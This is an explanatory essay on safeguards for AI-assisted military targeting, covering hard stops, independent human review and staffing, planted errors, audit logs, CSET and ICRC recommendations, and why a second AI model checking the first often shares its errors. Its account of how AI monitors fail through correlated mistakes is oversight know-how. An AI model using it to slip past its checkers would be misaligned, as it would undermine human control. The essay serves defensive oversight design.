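Hospitals distinguish between two kinds of computer warning. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that a soft stop usually requires the user only to acknowledge a message. A hard stop blocks a dangerous order, or allows it only after a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist. In a targeting system, a hard stop could keep the approve button inactive until someone had attached a recent image, even if the reviewer saw no reason to ask for one.

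Medical alerts also carry risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that an alert that was close to a hard stop caused clinically important delays in treatment. People who see too many warnings can start to dismiss them all, and the same review cites research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

Hard stops therefore suit a few checks with clear answers, such as whether anyone has searched for schools at the location. Crews defending themselves against missiles would need an exemption. In other urgent cases, a second officer could authorise an override and record the reason. The software can record that someone opened an image, but not whether they looked at it carefully.

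### Limits on use

A commander can also restrict where staff may use a system and for which tasks. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, show why with the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. They also worry about language models advertised as all-purpose assistants, because officers will probably try them on tasks for which nobody has tested them.

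Such limits can be hard to follow. When snow made American models perform poorly in Ukraine, a strict rule would have required analysts to stop using them until developers had retrained and tested them. That would have been safer for anyone the models might have misidentified, but analysts would have had to search by hand in the meantime. Limits will be easier to follow if a headquarters has planned for that work.

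### Training with planted errors

Ordinary practice doesn't eliminate over-reliance, so trainers can plant errors for staff to find, as hospitals have done. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff prepared a dose of a strong painkiller in a room full of deliberate mistakes, such as an expired drug and a patient's wristband that didn't match the record. They caught or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the required double-check. The hazard results alone might have hidden this weakness. These figures don't show that the exercise made anyone more careful afterwards.

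Supervisors could also plant errors in analysts' daily work. If one label in 20 is wrong and a supervisor adds another wrong one to every 20, analysts find mistakes about twice as often, which may keep them alert. The supervisor also learns what share of errors analysts catch, which is otherwise hard to know. But the extra labels take time to review, and the system must prevent any planted target from reaching a weapon.

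### Independent review and enough reviewers

Suppose software nominates 3,000 targets, of which 5 percent, or 150, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors leaves 15, and a second reviewer with separate evidence and the same success rate would leave one or two. But if all 150 errors come from one faulty record system, and the reviewer checks each target against that same system, all 150 may get through, however careful the reviewer is. Adding reviewers who consult the same records won't help.

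Real errors are likely to have mixed causes. If 100 of the 150 came from old records and 50 from misread images, a reviewer who only rechecked the images might catch 45 and miss 105. The reviewer would seem to be doing well because they had caught nearly every error the images could reveal.

Hospitals have found it hard to keep checks independent. Many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* cites observations in which nurses did these checks more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

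*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, attributes such checks partly to a lack of staff and time. Some nurses also thought checking familiar medicines was pointless. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A reviewer who sees the same naval base on the list every year could easily reason the same way.

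To make the check independent, the reviewer should receive the location and recent images without the existing label, and say what the place is before seeing the file. Checking 3,000 nominations at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts could check 480 a day, so the whole list would take them more than six days. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Under that rule, reviewers will probably approve targets quickly unless commanders provide enough reviewers or limit the list to what they can handle.

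A limit means some targets have to wait, and mobile ones may escape. Hiring reviewers may cost less than it first seems. If 20 people can do targeting work that once took 2,000, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, a force could keep ten reviewers and still cut nearly all of the 2,000 posts.

### Using a second AI to check the first

Software can check 3,000 nominations much faster than ten people can. Its value depends on how often both programs make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each program accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

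*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two programs check 1,000 wrong nominations, and the first accepts 10 percent of them and the second 5 percent. If their errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), five get past both. If the first program accepts every wrong nomination that the second accepts, 50 get past both, as many as would get past the second alone. With a correlation of 0.3, about 25 get past both.

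A correlation of that size is realistic. Gorbett and his co-authors tested pairs of 15 openly available models on true and false statements, and found average correlations of about 0.25 to 0.4, depending on the method and the pair. Judging by the models' written answers, both models in a pair accepted about 13 percent of the false statements.

Buying the second model from another company doesn't solve the problem. In the same tests, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from one family, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was nearly the same. Differences in the models' accuracy mattered more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same of more accurate models. A different kind of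 program may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and another type of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places. Adding more models doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

Contradictions can reveal some errors that models share. Staff could ask each model whether a building is in military use, and separately whether it is purely civilian. If a model answers yes to both, at least one answer must be wrong, and staff can see this without knowing how the building is actually used. But two models given the old record on the school in Minab would probably have called the building military and denied that it was civilian. Each model's answers would have been consistent and identical to the other's, so they would not have revealed the error.

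Two programs are therefore likely to err on the same case if both read the same record, or if they learned from similar examples and the case is unlike any of them. A checker is more useful if it brings in new evidence. Even a less capable model could have found the school by searching business listings. Since the strike, the US military has added checks of this kind to Maven. REASON, an American intelligence programme announced in 2023, applies a similar idea to analysts' reports. Its software is meant to suggest sources the analyst hasn't used and ways to improve the argument, according to the Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023). However, a person has to resolve every false alarm that such a checker raises.

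### Records, audits and the power to stop

Logs let investigators reconstruct a decision and help auditors find problems before they cause deaths. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person who is accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets, and to keep logs that include the models' written reasoning. That reasoning isn't always reliable, so it is more useful to record what the officer's screen showed, how old the data was, how long the officer looked at it and how many targets the officer refused. If an officer refuses no targets for a month, the list may have been accurate or the officer may have approved it without checking, so auditors would also have to recheck a random sample of approved targets. They should also sample objects the software didn't flag, because a log of nominated targets doesn't show which targets the software missed.

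Secrecy limits who can read such records, and people who fear punishment may report fewer mistakes. CSET proposes a model that armed forces already know, the reporting of accidents and near-accidents in their safety programmes. This is one of its five recommendations to commanders from 2025. The ICRC published 16 preliminary recommendations the same year, for developers and states as well as users. They overlap considerably:

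| | CSET | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Commanders set the time, place and context | First ask whether to use a system at all; then only for tasks that testers have covered |
| Training | Operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination | Users learn the system's weaknesses and their own biases, and keep practising in realistic exercises |
| Repeated checks | Units regularly renew their certification | Developers test again after changes or poor results in use |
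| Responsibility | Each unit has a responsible AI officer | Commanders and combatants stay responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful |
| Mistakes | The AI officer records software flaws and user errors | Users review how the system performed and how people responded to it |

CSET's list is easier for a unit to adopt because it assigns specific jobs to specific people. The ICRC's list goes further in protecting civilians. It includes tests with realistic civilian behaviour, and tools designed to protect civilians. These tools could include software that recognises protective emblems such as the red cross. Neither list gives the number of reviewers needed for a given number of targets, although several of the other safeguards depend on that number.

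The ICRC also wants forces to have a procedure for suspending a system when problems appear, until someone has fixed and retested it. Suspending a system during a war would be hard for a headquarters that no longer has the staff to work without it. Regular exercises with the system switched off would show commanders whether their staff could do so.
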